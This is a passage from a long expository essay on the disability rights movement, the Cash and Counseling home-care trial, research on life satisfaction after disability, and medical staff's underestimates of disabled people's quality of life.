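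Taking sides has its own dangers. Hunt wrote that social scientists could serve either the oppressed or their oppressors, with no middle way. If so, any finding the movement disliked would only prove that the researcher was on the wrong side. Miller and Gwynne had dismissed the residents' complaints in much the same way. Hunt's best arguments, about the missing comparison and the poor sample, did not depend on his caring what happened to Le Court.

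### Berkeley and the federal building

In 1962, the year the Le Court residents approached the Tavistock, Ed Roberts enrolled at the University of California, Berkeley. Polio had paralysed him from the neck down at 14, and he slept in an iron lung, a machine that breathes for the patient. California's rehabilitation agency had at first refused to pay for his studies because it thought he would never be able to work. The dormitories could not take the iron lung, so he lived in the campus hospital. Other severely disabled students joined him there and called themselves the Rolling Quads. When a state counsellor tried to remove two of them from the programme, the rest protested until the agency relented.

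In 1970 the students used federal money to set up their own service. It helped disabled students find attendants and accessible flats, and repaired their wheelchairs. Disabled people in the town wanted the same help, and in 1972 the group founded the Center for Independent Living, which disabled people ran themselves. In 1975 the governor put Roberts in charge of the state agency that had judged him unemployable.

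The movement's first national victory concerned Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which bans discrimination against disabled people in any programme that receives federal money. Congressional aides had written the section, borrowing the wording of earlier civil rights law, and disabled people had done little to get it passed. It had little effect without detailed regulations, which successive administrations put off signing. In 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, wanted time to review the draft regulations, and activists feared that he would weaken them.

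On 5 April 1977 protesters occupied the department's offices in Washington, San Francisco and several other cities. Most occupations ended quickly, but in San Francisco more than a hundred people stayed for over three weeks, some without the equipment or attendants they relied on at home. Judith Heumann, who had come to Berkeley from New York, was among the leaders. The Black Panther Party brought hot meals, and the city's mayor and several trade unions also helped. Califano signed the regulations on 28 April without the changes the protesters had feared.

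The occupation is good evidence that disabled people could force officials to act, but it also shows how much they relied on others. Other people had written the law that supported their demands, and the protesters could not have stayed so long without allies who fed them and local politicians who did not want the police to carry them out.

In his 1979 paper *Independent Living*, the American disability researcher Gerben DeJong gave the movement a theory that contrasted it with rehabilitation, the professional effort to restore lost abilities. In rehabilitation, the problem is a person's impairment or lack of job skills, a professional is in charge of solving it, and success means doing as much as possible unaided. For the independent living movement, the problem is dependence on professionals and relatives, along with inaccessible surroundings. The remedies are advice from other disabled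 people, the removal of barriers, and control over services. Success means directing one's own life.

Suppose a man can dress himself in two hours, or in fifteen minutes with an attendant. A therapist who measures independence by what the man can do unaided will want him to practise dressing. The man may prefer to hire the attendant and get to work on time. Therapists can still teach him things he wants to learn, so the two approaches conflict mainly over who sets the goal.

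DeJong noted that the movement drew mostly on young and middle-aged adults with conditions such as spinal cord injury, polio and cerebral palsy. The Berkeley students were also clever, determined and used to arguing with officials, so their success did not show that a frail woman of 85 could manage her own helpers.

The idea soon reached Le Court. Around 1980 a group of residents, including John Evans, began negotiating with the authorities that paid for their places. They asked the authorities to spend the money on housing and helpers outside the home instead, and over the next few years several of them moved out. British councils could not lawfully give disabled people cash to buy their own care until Parliament changed the law in 1996.

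### A randomized test of control

In the United States, Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for help at home with tasks such as bathing, dressing and eating. Traditionally the money goes to an agency, whose staff choose the helper, set the hours and check the work. Under consumer direction, the disabled person hires, schedules and dismisses the helpers. She can choose someone she trusts to wash her, and schedule him for six in the morning if that is when she gets up.

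Arkansas, New Jersey and Florida tried a version called Cash and Counseling. Carlson, Dale and colleagues (2005) describe how it worked in *Effect of Consumer Direction on Adults' Personal Care and Well-Being in Arkansas*. Each person got a monthly allowance in place of agency care and wrote a plan for spending it. A counsellor reviewed the plan and gave advice on hiring and firing. A fiscal agent checked time sheets against the plan before issuing cheques, and handled payroll taxes. People could hire relatives, though not a spouse in Arkansas, and could buy things that reduced their need for help, such as a ramp or a microwave. Those who could not or did not want to manage this themselves could name a representative, usually a relative or friend.

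This control had limits, because the state still assessed how much help a person needed and set the allowance to match. The median allowance ranged from $313 a month in Arkansas to $1,097 in New Jersey.

Critics worried mostly about the consumers' welfare. Untrained workers might give poor care, and without a nurse's supervision problems could go unnoticed. A helper might fall ill with nobody to replace him. Consumers might misspend the money, and relatives might exploit them or charge for help they had once given for free. Some advocates for the elderly accepted consumer direction for younger disabled people but thought it unsafe for anyone frail or confused. Home care agencies also stood to lose business. Supporters answered that nobody had shown nurses' supervision kept people any safer.

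Between December 1998 and July 2002, 5,581 adult volunteers joined the study. None of the states screened out people who seemed unlikely to cope. After a first interview, the researchers randomly assigned each person to the new programme or to the usual agency services. They interviewed both groups again nine months later, reaching 88 percent of those offered the allowance and 83 percent of the others. They compared everyone offered the allowance, including those who did not take it up, with everyone not offered it, because the people who took it up might already have differed from the rest.

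| | Arkansas | New Jersey | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger adults very satisfied with life: offered the allowance | 43.4% | 37.5% | 63.5% |
| Younger adults very satisfied with life: agency care as usual | 22.9% | 21.0% | 50.2% |
| Older adults very satisfied with life: offered the allowance | 55.5% | 47.1% | 35.9% |
| Older adults very satisfied with life: agency care as usual | 37.0% | 25.3% | 27.9% |
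| Younger adults drawing the allowance after nine months | 77% | 61% | 54% |
| Older adults drawing the allowance after nine months | 72% | 61% | 39% |

"Younger" means under 65 in Arkansas and New Jersey and under 60 in Florida, where nearly nine in ten of the younger group had developmental disabilities. These are very large effects for a change in who manages the help. The effect on people who received the allowance was probably larger, since the averages include many who never received it.

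Despite the fears about safety, Carlson and colleagues found that people offered the allowance did not do significantly worse on any health measure, and did better on several. Among younger adults in Arkansas, 5.9 percent of those offered the allowance had new or worsening bedsores, compared with 12.6 percent of those with agency care. In New Jersey, 18.7 percent had fallen in the past month, compared with 28 percent of the agency group. Neglect by paid helpers was also less common. In Arkansas, 14.1 percent of the younger adults with paid help reported it, compared with 33.5 percent in the agency group.

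One result was worse for people offered the allowance. After nine months, 96.9 percent of the younger Floridians offered it were still living in the community, meaning that they had not died or entered a hospital or nursing home, compared with 99 percent of those not offered it. The difference is barely statistically significant and may well be due to chance, since the study made so many comparisons. In New Jersey, the difference ran in the opposite direction.

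The results for older adults matter most to the dispute over paternalism, because critics most wanted to protect that group. In Arkansas and New Jersey, older adults benefited nearly as much as younger adults. Florida's results for older adults were weaker, mainly because so few of them ever started on the allowance. Florida expected people to contact their counsellor themselves to set up a plan, while counsellors in the other two states did more to get people started. Some people evidently need a lot of help before they can take control.

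It is harder to say how much of the benefit came from control itself. Arkansas was short of home care workers, and only 67.8 percent of the younger adults left with the agencies were getting any paid care after nine months, compared with 94.5 percent of those offered the allowance. Some people may have been happier simply because someone turned up. In New Jersey and Florida, the younger adults offered the allowance also got more hours of paid help. But in Arkansas the average paid hours were the same in both groups. Those offered the allowance there got 23 fewer hours of help in total over two weeks, because relatives did less unpaid work, yet were more satisfied with their care. Still, the allowance let people hire a daughter or a neighbour whom no agency would have sent, which both solved the shortage and gave them control.

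Disappointment is another possible explanation, but the figures show little sign of it. Everyone in the study had applied for the allowance, and those who lost the draw knew it, so they might have rated their lives lower out of annoyance. At the start, 36.3 percent of the younger Arkansans with paid services were dissatisfied with their care, and nine months later 31.4 percent of the agency group were. The two figures cover slightly different people, but dissatisfaction should have risen if annoyance at losing the draw had lowered the ratings.

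A more serious weakness is that relatives or other proxies often answered for the disabled person. They did so in half of the nine-month interviews in New Jersey, 60 percent in Arkansas and nearly 75 percent in Florida. A relative who is happy with the arrangement may overestimate how happy the disabled person is with it. Most of the health measures also came from the interviews rather than medical records, though reports of bedsores or falls depend less on opinion than reports of satisfaction do.

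Nine months is also a short time, and volunteers are likely to be the people the programme suits best. The results support offering consumer direction to those who want it, but not imposing it on everyone. The programme let people go back to an agency whenever they wished.

None of the three states had expected the allowance to save money. Later analyses by the same research firm, Mathematica, found that Medicaid spent more on personal care for people offered the allowance, largely because they received help that the agencies had promised but failed to deliver. Lower spending on nursing homes and other services offset part of the increase. An official could fairly object that staff shortages had kept the budget down by limiting care, but that is a poor argument for keeping the agencies in charge.

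Everyone in the trial already lived in the community, so it did not compare homes like Le Court with life outside them. It did support the residents' more general claim that disabled people could run their own daily lives without coming to harm. The researchers were contractors paid by the federal government and a foundation, and they had no commitment to the movement. Hunt had said that such people could not judge the matter clearly, but these researchers did so by asking disabled people, or those close to them, how their lives were going and comparing the answers with those of similar people under the usual system.

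### Home care in 2025 and 2026

Consumer direction is now an ordinary part of American home care. A national inventory for 2023 counted more than 1.5 million people who directed their own services. Most states let at least some of them pay relatives.

Access to home care is much less secure than the idea of independent living. Medicaid requires states to cover nursing homes, but most home care is optional, so states that need to save money can cut it more easily. In 2025 more than 600,000 people were on state waiting lists for home and community services, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. That July, Congress passed a law that the Congressional Budget Office expected to reduce federal Medicaid spending by about $900 billion over ten years. Most of the reductions were due to start after 2026, and disability organisations expected states to respond by cutting home care.

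Section 504 is also under challenge. In 2024 seventeen states, led by Texas, sued over new regulations that strengthened the duty to serve disabled people outside institutions, and asked the court to declare Section 504 itself unconstitutional. After disabled people protested, the states said in 2025 that they were not trying to abolish Section 504. In early 2026 a smaller group of them was still contesting the duty to provide services in the community.

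New York had one of the largest consumer-directed programmes in the country, with hundreds of companies handling the payroll. In 2025 the state replaced nearly all of them with a single contractor to save money and reduce fraud. Disabled people kept the right to choose their helpers, but many helpers reported late or missing wages during the changeover. Disabled people can still lose the helpers they choose if whoever runs the payroll fails to pay the wages.

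## How disabled people and others rate life with a disability

The researchers who tested home care allowances judged them partly by how satisfied disabled people said they were with their lives. Many outsiders distrust such answers because disabled people tend to rate their lives much higher than outsiders expect, a gap researchers call the disability paradox. This gap bears on experts' claim to know what life with an impairment is like. An official who wrongly believes that a paralysed woman must be miserable may overrule her in an attempt to help.

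For *The disability paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. Among those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 percent said their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger found that quality of life depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on living in harmony with other people and one's surroundings. This was true whether people rated their lives as good or poor.

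The interviews included only disabled people, so they cannot show that disabled people are about as happy as anyone else, although disability scholars often cite studies like this one as evidence of that. They also did not measure how the same people felt before they became disabled, and 153 people are too few to represent disabled people in general. Nearly half of those with moderate to serious disabilities did not call their quality of life good, so the result is surprising only to someone who expected hardly any of them to call it good.

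### Why outsiders expect misery

Outsiders imagining a disabled person's life may think only about what the disability takes away and overlook the person's work, relationships and pleasures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) includes Connie Panzarino's description of her life at 42. She was mostly paralysed, could swallow only puréed food, and needed an assistant to reposition her every twenty minutes. She also ran a psychotherapy practice, owned her home, had a lover, travelled, stroked her cat with her chin, and took her blender out to dinner with friends.

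Psychologists call this mistake the focusing illusion. In a well-known 1998 study by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, students in California and the Midwest were equally satisfied with life, but both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. The illusion may explain less about disability than it seems to. Peter Ubel and colleagues looked for it in healthy people's ratings of chronic illness in 2001, and their results made it a less plausible cause of the gap.

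There is better evidence that outsiders underestimate adaptation, meaning the partial or full recovery of well-being after a lasting change. In a 1978 survey, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. The gap alone does not show which group was wrong, since patients might have been overstating how well they felt or forgetting their bad days.

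In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) measured people's moods as they felt them. They studied 49 patients with kidney failure, who spent about three hours on a dialysis machine three times a week, and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. Everyone carried a handheld computer for a week. It beeped at random moments, usually once in every 90 minutes of the day, and they rated how pleasant their mood had been just before the beep, on a scale from −2 to 2.

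Both groups were happy on balance. The patients' mood averaged 0.70 and the healthy people's 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the healthy people imagined being on dialysis themselves, they predicted an average mood of −0.38, which means they expected to be unhappy on balance.

The study was small and could easily have missed a difference of less than about 0.23 points. Only 35 percent of the patients the researchers approached agreed to take part, but those who declined gave similar ratings on a short questionnaire, so the volunteers were probably not unusually cheerful. The patients remembered their week accurately on average, while the healthy people remembered theirs as worse than it had been.

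The patients made a mistake too. They thought their average mood would have been 1.16 if they had never had kidney trouble, well above what the healthy people actually reported. They knew what living with dialysis was like, but they apparently had little more idea than anyone else of how much it had changed their happiness.

### Whether the answers mean what they seem to

People may mean something different by a score of 7 out of 10 after an illness than they did before it, a change called response shift. Before her illness, a woman might have given a 7 to a week in which she worked, went running and saw friends, and now she might give it to a week without much pain.

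Riis and colleagues could not rule out that patients and healthy people used the rating scale differently, since one person's "very pleasant" may be another's "slightly pleasant". They doubted that this explained much of the disagreement, and cited a 2003 study by Jonathan Baron and colleagues. If the two groups disagreed only because they used a vague scale differently, their ratings should have been closer together on a scale with clearly defined points. Baron and colleagues found that they were further apart.

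Interviews with 13 people with spinal cord injuries in Stockholm show how hard it can be to tell whether someone's life has improved or their standards have dropped. For *Quality of life after spinal cord injury*, Stenimahitis, Guenna Holmgren and colleagues (2026) asked them to rate several parts of their lives from 0 to 10. On average, they rated their lives as a whole 8.23, but their physical well-being only 5.92. They described adjusting their expectations and comparing themselves with people who had worse injuries. They also grieved for running and cycling, and complained about pain, inaccessible workplaces and too little help at home. The gap between the two ratings suggests that they had not simply learned to call everything satisfactory. But the group was small and came from a single clinic, and nine of them had been injured more than twenty years earlier.

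A more troubling suspicion is that disabled people are content because they have stopped wanting what they cannot have. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone formed it by lowering their wishes to fit limited options. The political theorist Jon Elster illustrated this with Aesop's fox, who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. By this reasoning, a disabled person's satisfaction is not reliable evidence of how well their life is going.

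People seem to adapt better to a loss once they give up hope of reversing it. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients who had just had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. Over six months, patients with permanent colostomies adapted to them, while those whose colostomies might be reversed did not. The patients who adapted had arguably come to want less, but unlike the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, they didn't need to believe anything false. A person can stop longing for a working bowel and still think it good to have one.

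The suspicion is more plausible when people have had few chances to try anything else. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review of 39 studies, reports that adults with Down syndrome rated their lives higher than carers or relatives did. The reviewers suggest that the adults may have had too narrow a range of experience to compare their lives with, and that the carers may have been comparing those lives with their own. Both could be true, and either way the ratings don't show which group was more accurate. A man who has only ever lived in one home might need to see others before his satisfaction is good evidence of where he should live.

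### Following people before and after

In a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, people paralysed in accidents were happier than Brickman had expected, but much less happy than they remembered being before. *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* (Hiller, 2023) points out that the 29 people with spinal cord injuries in the study rated their past happiness at 4.41 out of 5 and their present happiness at only 2.96. The popular claim that people paralysed in accidents soon become as happy as they were before is usually traced to this study, which doesn't support it.

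Memories of happiness are unreliable, so it is better to question people before they become disabled as well as after. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas used two national surveys that interview the same people every year. The German survey followed 679 people for about seven years before they acquired a long-term disability and about seven years after. The British survey followed 272 for about three and a half years before and five years after. Life satisfaction in the two groups fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending mainly on severity, and recovered little. If scores follow a bell curve, the smaller fall would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 34th percentile, and the larger to about the 10th.

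Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, two economists working independently with the same surveys, found much more recovery. In the British data they studied people too disabled to work. They called someone severely disabled if he could not do at least one everyday activity, such as dressing or walking for ten minutes, and moderately disabled if he could do them all. They then estimated this relationship, with satisfaction measured from 1 to 7:

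life satisfaction = *a* × (disabled now) + *b* × (share of the last three years spent disabled) + *c* × (disabled now × that share) + other factors

The other factors included age, education and income. For severe disability, *a* was −0.600, *b* was −0.055 and *c* was 0.249. A newly disabled person therefore loses 0.600 points. Someone who has been disabled for all of the last three years loses 0.600 + 0.055 − 0.249, or about 0.41 points, so they have recovered roughly a third of the original drop.

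| Severity and statistical method | Drop when newly disabled | Drop after three years | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, fixed effects | 0.41 | 0.20 | about 50% |
| Severe, fixed effects | 0.60 | 0.41 | about 30% |
| Moderate, random effects | 0.63 | 0.77 | none |
| Severe, random effects | 0.96 | 1.06 | none |

Estimates of how far people adapt to disability depend heavily on the method. A fixed-effects model uses only the changes within each person's life. A random-effects model also uses differences between people, so if those who stay disabled for years were already less satisfied for some other reason, the results can look like a failure to adapt. This is a real risk in the British survey, where people who became disabled had averaged about 4.8 for satisfaction beforehand, compared with 5.28 for people who were not disabled.

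Oswald and Powdthavee thought that Lucas had found so little adaptation because his method resembled random effects, but they said they could not be certain. This explanation does not entirely fit, because Lucas measured falls from each person's own starting level. *Onset of disability and life satisfaction* (Pagán-Rodríguez, 2011) also used fixed effects, on German men of working age, and concluded that in time they returned to their earlier satisfaction. Of the general studies since 2000 that Hiller reviewed, only those by Pagán-Rodríguez found no lasting difference. The safest conclusion is that satisfaction partly recovers, though the exact extent is unknown.

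In most newer studies, satisfaction falls after people become disabled, and it falls further when the disability is more severe. In a doctoral thesis on British adults surveyed between 2009 and 2018, Poole (2022) found that the size of the fall depended most on how many activities a person had difficulty with.

*Life satisfaction 18 months and 10 years following spinal cord injury* (Dixon, Derrett and colleagues, 2023) followed 118 adults in New Zealand. Six months after their injury, 90 percent recalled having been satisfied with life before it. At 18 months 67 percent were satisfied, and at ten years 78 percent of those still taking part were. Part of this apparent recovery may be due to who dropped out, because only 63 people remained at ten years. Of those 63, 58 had been satisfied before their injury and 49 were satisfied at ten years. Among people with the most severe grade of injury,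 14 of 32 were satisfied at 18 months, and 11 of the 16 who remained were satisfied at ten years.

Hashmi, Keating and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, tracked 3,724 disabled Australians for up to ten years. They classed 33 percent as having a high quality of life throughout and 36.5 percent as having a low one, while the quality of life of the rest rose or fell. These figures are weaker evidence against the disability paradox than they seem, because the measure is partly built from questions about physical functioning. A man who cannot climb stairs loses points on it even if he lives happily in a bungalow. The differences among the disabled participants are more informative. Poor people were overrepresented in the low group, and psychosocial disabilities raised the odds of being in it more than physical ones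 did.

### How a life can be good and still have got worse

Outsiders compare the ratings disabled people give in interviews with the misery they had imagined, while Lucas used panel studies to compare a disabled person's rating with the same person's rating some years earlier. Someone who goes from very satisfied to fairly satisfied has lost something but still has a good life.

Hiller cites a large American survey from 1990 by Thomas Mehnert and colleagues, which found that more than two-thirds of disabled people were satisfied with their lives, but that disabled people were over four times as likely as others to be dissatisfied. Satisfaction fell with severity, from 86 percent of people with slight disabilities to 80 percent with moderate ones, 61 percent with somewhat severe ones and 49 percent with very severe ones. So outsiders are usually right that disability makes people less satisfied,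 but they greatly overestimate how much. Surveys of doctors and emergency staff have found the same pessimism, which also affects the weights that health economists give to different conditions. Scholars and activists who claim that disability makes no difference to satisfaction are also wrong, though by less than these outsiders.

These findings don't show how much of the fall comes from the impairment itself. People who become disabled often lose their jobs and much of their income. When Lucas adjusted for both, disabled people in the German survey were still 0.50 standard deviations below their starting point. But he could not adjust for steps at the library door, friends who stop calling, or an agency that fails to send a helper. The Arkansas home care trial suggests that these things matter a great deal.

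Some of the loss would remain even in the most considerate society. Multiple sclerosis disturbs sleep, and poor sleep makes people less happy. Hiller, who has had chronic migraines for decades, says they sometimes keep him from seeing people and that no change in society could entirely prevent this. He also warns that adjusting for employment can hide part of an impairment's effect, because some impairments would make it harder to work even if employers were fair. The social model is therefore more plausible as a claim that society causes much of the disadvantage rather than all of it.

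### Whether disability is a mere difference

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes (not the Barnes who defended the social model) argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that physical disability is a "mere difference", meaning that it makes a body unusual but does not by itself make someone worse off. She accepts that it can be bad for particular people, such as a devoted runner who can no longer run, and that prejudice and neglect make it worse for many. She does not extend the mere-difference claim to cognitive disabilities.

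Barnes relies on the many disabled people who say they are glad to be as they are, and objects to those who dismiss them as having adaptive preferences. On one common account, a preference is suspect if it makes someone content with an inferior option. Critics who apply this to a contented blind woman have to assume that being blind is inferior, which is the point in dispute, so they need independent evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people's wishes also change when they emigrate, marry or have children, and hardly anyone considers their satisfaction suspect.

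Barnes is right about that account. Elster's own version concerns how a preference formed, and a critic can question that without assuming that blindness is bad. But the critic then has to show that this particular woman deceived herself, and should be willing to ask whether contented parents have done the same.

Hiller avoids the problem by accepting what disabled people say about their own lives. Anyone who trusts those who say their lives are good should also trust those who say their lives have got worse, and on average satisfaction falls. He also checked the research behind Barnes's position. She had quoted two legal scholars who wrote that "a massive body of research" showed little or no permanent loss of enjoyment. They cited three works: a polemic against assisted suicide, a study of spinal cord injury alone, and the 1990 survey in which disabled people were four times as likely to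 be dissatisfied. Hiller concludes that the mere-difference view is probably false, although disabled people typically live good lives and have good reason to be proud.

Whether Hiller's evidence counts against Barnes depends on what "by itself" means. She may mean only that disability is not bad apart from its effects and from what a person happens to want. Falling averages cannot refute that, but it is a weak claim, because very few things are bad in that sense. If she means that disabled people in a fair society would do as well as everyone else, Hiller's evidence counts against her, though not decisively, because no one has surveyed such a society.

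Other critics, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu, appeal to moral intuitions. They argue that if disability were neutral, causing it would be no worse than curing it, yet almost everyone thinks it is worse. Barnes replies that even if disability is neutral, blinding someone without her consent is wrong because it interferes with her life, she may hate being blind, and learning to live as a blind person is hard even if the life that follows is good. Where none of these reasons applies, Barnes suspects that people still think causing disability is worse because they already believe disability is bad. Kahane and Savulescu answer that philosophers routinely test theories against intuitions.

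Jeff McMahan asks what it would be like to have every disability at once. It would plainly be terrible, and not only because of discrimination, so he infers that each disability must contribute some of the harm. This does not quite follow, because one sense can make up for the lack of another. A blind woman can enjoy music and a deaf man can enjoy paintings, and either may get as much from art as anybody could want. Someone who can neither see nor hear has lost far more than the sum of two small losses.

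Campbell and Stramondo (2017), in *The Complicated Relationship of Disability and Well-Being*, reject both the view that disability is typically bad and the view that it is simply neutral. They say that most disabilities are neutral in the sense of not being bad in themselves, but that disability shapes so much of a person's life that its effects are both good and bad. They add that nobody can know how a particular disabled person would have fared without the disability.

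Hiller replies that the same reasoning would prevent us from saying that smoking causes cancer. Two men may smoke equally and only one get cancer, yet large studies still reveal the average effect. This is a good answer to anyone who says that no generalisation is possible, but it is less helpful to a person deciding about her own life, because two conditions with the same average effect can carry very different risks. One might be a slight nuisance to everybody, while another leaves nearly everyone unaffected and a few in constant agony. The disagreement seems smaller than the slogans suggest, since several philosophers who deny that disability is usually a serious harm accept that it is more likely than not to leave a person slightly worse off.

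### Experiences that change the standard

The philosopher L. A. Paul has raised a problem that better surveys would not solve. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is deciding whether to become a vampire. Everyone who has become one recommends it, but they are judging as vampires, and a human cannot know in advance what it is like.

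Becoming disabled can change what a person values. Suppose a competitive cyclist breaks her back, and five years later cares more about teaching than she did about racing. Before the accident she would have rated her present life very low, and now she rates it high. She need not have been mistaken either time. If so, response shift is sometimes a change in the person rather than an error in the measurement, and there may be no neutral standard for deciding which rating is correct.

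This makes her answer harder for outsiders to dismiss, but it also limits what they can infer from it. Her being glad of her life now does not show that the accident was good for her, much less that anyone would have been entitled to cause it. If it did, an authority could justify almost anything it did to people by changing them until they approved. Likewise, being glad after a cure does not show that the cure was good for the person or that anyone was entitled to impose it, and a cure can also disrupt a life that someone has built around an impairment.

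Paul's argument is weaker where people's standards stay the same. The dialysis patients still thought they would have been happier with healthy kidneys, even if they overestimated how much happier. The people in Stockholm had adjusted to a great deal, but not to pain.

### What people can report about their own lives

Disabled people's reports are most reliable about how they feel at the moment, and that is enough to refute many gloomy predictions. The reports are less reliable about a life the person has not lived. In a 1992 survey cited by Hiller, people disabled from birth were more satisfied than people who became disabled later, with average scores of 5.30 and 4.97. They may have been happier because they had never lost anything or because they had less to compare their lives with, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

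Small changes in a survey can also alter the answers. Dylan Smith and colleagues found that people with Parkinson's disease who were told a study was about Parkinson's reported less satisfaction than those who thought it was about the general population. This is no reason to prefer an outsider's estimate, since healthy people's answers also shift with the wording and their mood.

A deeper objection is that satisfaction may not be all that matters. The philosopher Dan Brock held that serious disabilities could deprive even happy people of valuable activities and of some control over their lives. If he was right, happiness ratings alone could not show how good a life is, and someone would still have to decide which activities a good life requires. Experts can easily get this wrong, as Martha Nussbaum did. Her early lists of what people need to flourish included the use of all five senses, which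 implied that no blind or deaf person could flourish. From about 2000 she listed only the use of "the senses", in any combination, because many disabled people were evidently flourishing without all five.

Researchers also know least about some of the people whose lives others are most likely to judge. The New Zealand study left out people with significant cognitive injuries or serious difficulty communicating, and the dialysis study left out people with dementia. The general surveys include hardly any children with infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which destroys the nervous system and usually kills in early childhood. A wheelchair user's report that she is satisfied with her life is no evidence that such a child has a good life. Someone else has to judge that from the child's pain, comfort and response to other people.

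## Doctors' estimates of patients' lives and the treatment that follows

After a serious accident, a doctor may have only minutes to decide how hard to try to save someone who cannot speak. The decision depends mostly on whether treatment will work. But a doctor who thinks the patient would be better off dead might try less hard, or make giving up sound like the kinder choice when talking to the family. There is good evidence that medical staff underestimate the quality of life of severely disabled people, but much less evidence about how often this changes the treatment they give.

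### What emergency staff imagined

*Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury* (Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues, 1994) surveyed emergency nurses, technicians and doctors at three trauma centres, asking them to imagine living with a severe spinal cord injury. It compared their 153 replies with earlier answers from 128 people who had such injuries. Eighteen percent of the staff imagined they would be glad to be alive, while 92 percent of the injured people were. Seventeen percent of the staff expected an average or better quality of life, and 86 percent of the injured people reported one.

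Forty-one percent of the staff thought that efforts to resuscitate people with these injuries were too aggressive, and 28 percent thought that a patient's future quality of life should affect what staff do. Forty-five percent would want only pain relief if they were injured this way themselves.

Kenneth Gerhart and the filmmaker Barry Corbet, who was himself paraplegic, later published more of the answers. *Uninformed Consent* (1995) presents the staff's opinions of themselves alongside injured people's opinions of themselves and the opinions the staff thought they would have of themselves if injured.

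| Share who agreed that they | Staff, about themselves | People with the injury | Staff, imagining the injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| had worth as a person | 98% | 95% | 55% |
| were broadly satisfied with themselves | 95% | 72% | 57% |
| sometimes felt useless | 50% | 73% | 91% |
| sometimes thought they were no good | 26% | 39% | 83% |

The staff were right that injured people would think somewhat less of themselves, but they greatly overestimated the difference, most of all on whether injured people would still feel they were worth anything.

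The comparison has a weakness, because the injured group included only people who had survived and agreed to answer. Anyone who refused a ventilator and died is missing, and those people might have been the least glad to be alive. This could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. Even if every person who answered were matched by a missing person who would rather have died, 46 percent of the combined group would still have been glad to be alive, well over twice the share the staff predicted.

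### Whether four-fifths of doctors are biased

*Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 714 American doctors in seven specialties. Of these, 82.4 percent said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than other people. Only 40.7 percent were very confident that they could give disabled patients the same quality of care as other patients.

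Iezzoni and colleagues suggest that many of these doctors may be biased. They point out that four-fifths of doctors would hardly say the same about patients from ethnic minorities. But the doctors were rating the quality of life of disabled people "in general", and the 82.4 percent combines those who answered "a little worse" with those who answered "a lot worse". In the panel studies, satisfaction did fall on average after people became disabled, so a doctor who ticked "a little worse" was probably right. Doctors who had a significant disability, or a relative with one, were about as likely as the rest to think quality of life was worse (84 percent against 82), which is hard to explain if the belief comes only from unfamiliarity.

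A doctor who correctly estimates how satisfied patients are with their lives on average can still be wrong about an individual patient. *Feeling Trapped and Optimistic* (Weckwerth, Gaschler and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which the average person without a major impairment was more satisfied with life than about 78 percent of people with spinal cord injuries. The difference is large, but about one in five of the injured people were still more satisfied than the average uninjured person. A doctor cannot tell from a spinal scan whether a patient will be one of them.

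The figure on confidence is more worrying because it concerns the doctors' own work. Doctors who were very confident of giving equal care had about three and a half times the odds of strongly welcoming disabled patients into their practices. Their opinion of disabled people's quality of life made no significant difference. Poor training may therefore be a bigger barrier to ordinary care for disabled people than pessimism about their lives, though a doctor's attitude to new patients may be a poor guide to decisions in intensive care.

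### How an estimate could change treatment

Iezzoni and colleagues did not test whether doctors' opinions affected treatment, but they cite interviews in which disabled people described how false assumptions had harmed them. Some doctors did not offer women cervical screening or discuss contraception because they assumed the women were not sexually active. Others assumed that disabled women with early breast cancer would not mind losing a breast. Some refused to numb the skin before a biopsy on the leg of a patient with a spinal cord injury, wrongly believing that no such patient can feel pain there. The interviews cannot show how common these mistakes are. Most of the mistakes concern facts, or what a woman wants, much more than how good a disabled life is, and the doctor could have corrected them by asking the patient.

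Decisions about life support are harder to study. Gerhart and Corbet argue that bias affects what staff tell patients and families in the first days after an injury. A doctor might truthfully tell a family that their daughter will never breathe on her own again, without adding that most people in her position say they are glad to be alive. The family then has to imagine her life, and they may imagine it to be as bad as the emergency staff did. Gerhart and Corbet's claim is plausible, but they did not measure this effect.

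The same is true of do-not-resuscitate orders, which tell staff not to try to restart a patient's heart if it stops. Resuscitation often fails in very ill people and can injure them, so a doctor may have good reasons to suggest such an order for a disabled patient. To find out whether pessimism about disability leads to extra orders, researchers would have to compare patients with different disabilities but the same chance of recovery, which neither survey did.

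Gerhart and Corbet cite a survey of 37 people who had injured their spinal cords one to six years earlier and needed a ventilator at the time. Most were glad that doctors had ventilated them, and 86 percent would choose it again.

They also describe two men who, after years of paralysis, asked American courts for permission to come off their ventilators. Larry McAfee won his case in Georgia, but he decided to go on living after people with similar injuries sent him ideas and people in the community offered practical help. Kenneth Bergstedt, in Nevada, had depended on his parents for more than twenty years. His mother was dead, his father was dying, and he was afraid of what would happen next. The judges wanted to be sure he knew about other sources of care, but he died before they ruled. Both men knew far better than any doctor what life on a ventilator was like, but McAfee, at least, did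 not know what help he could get.

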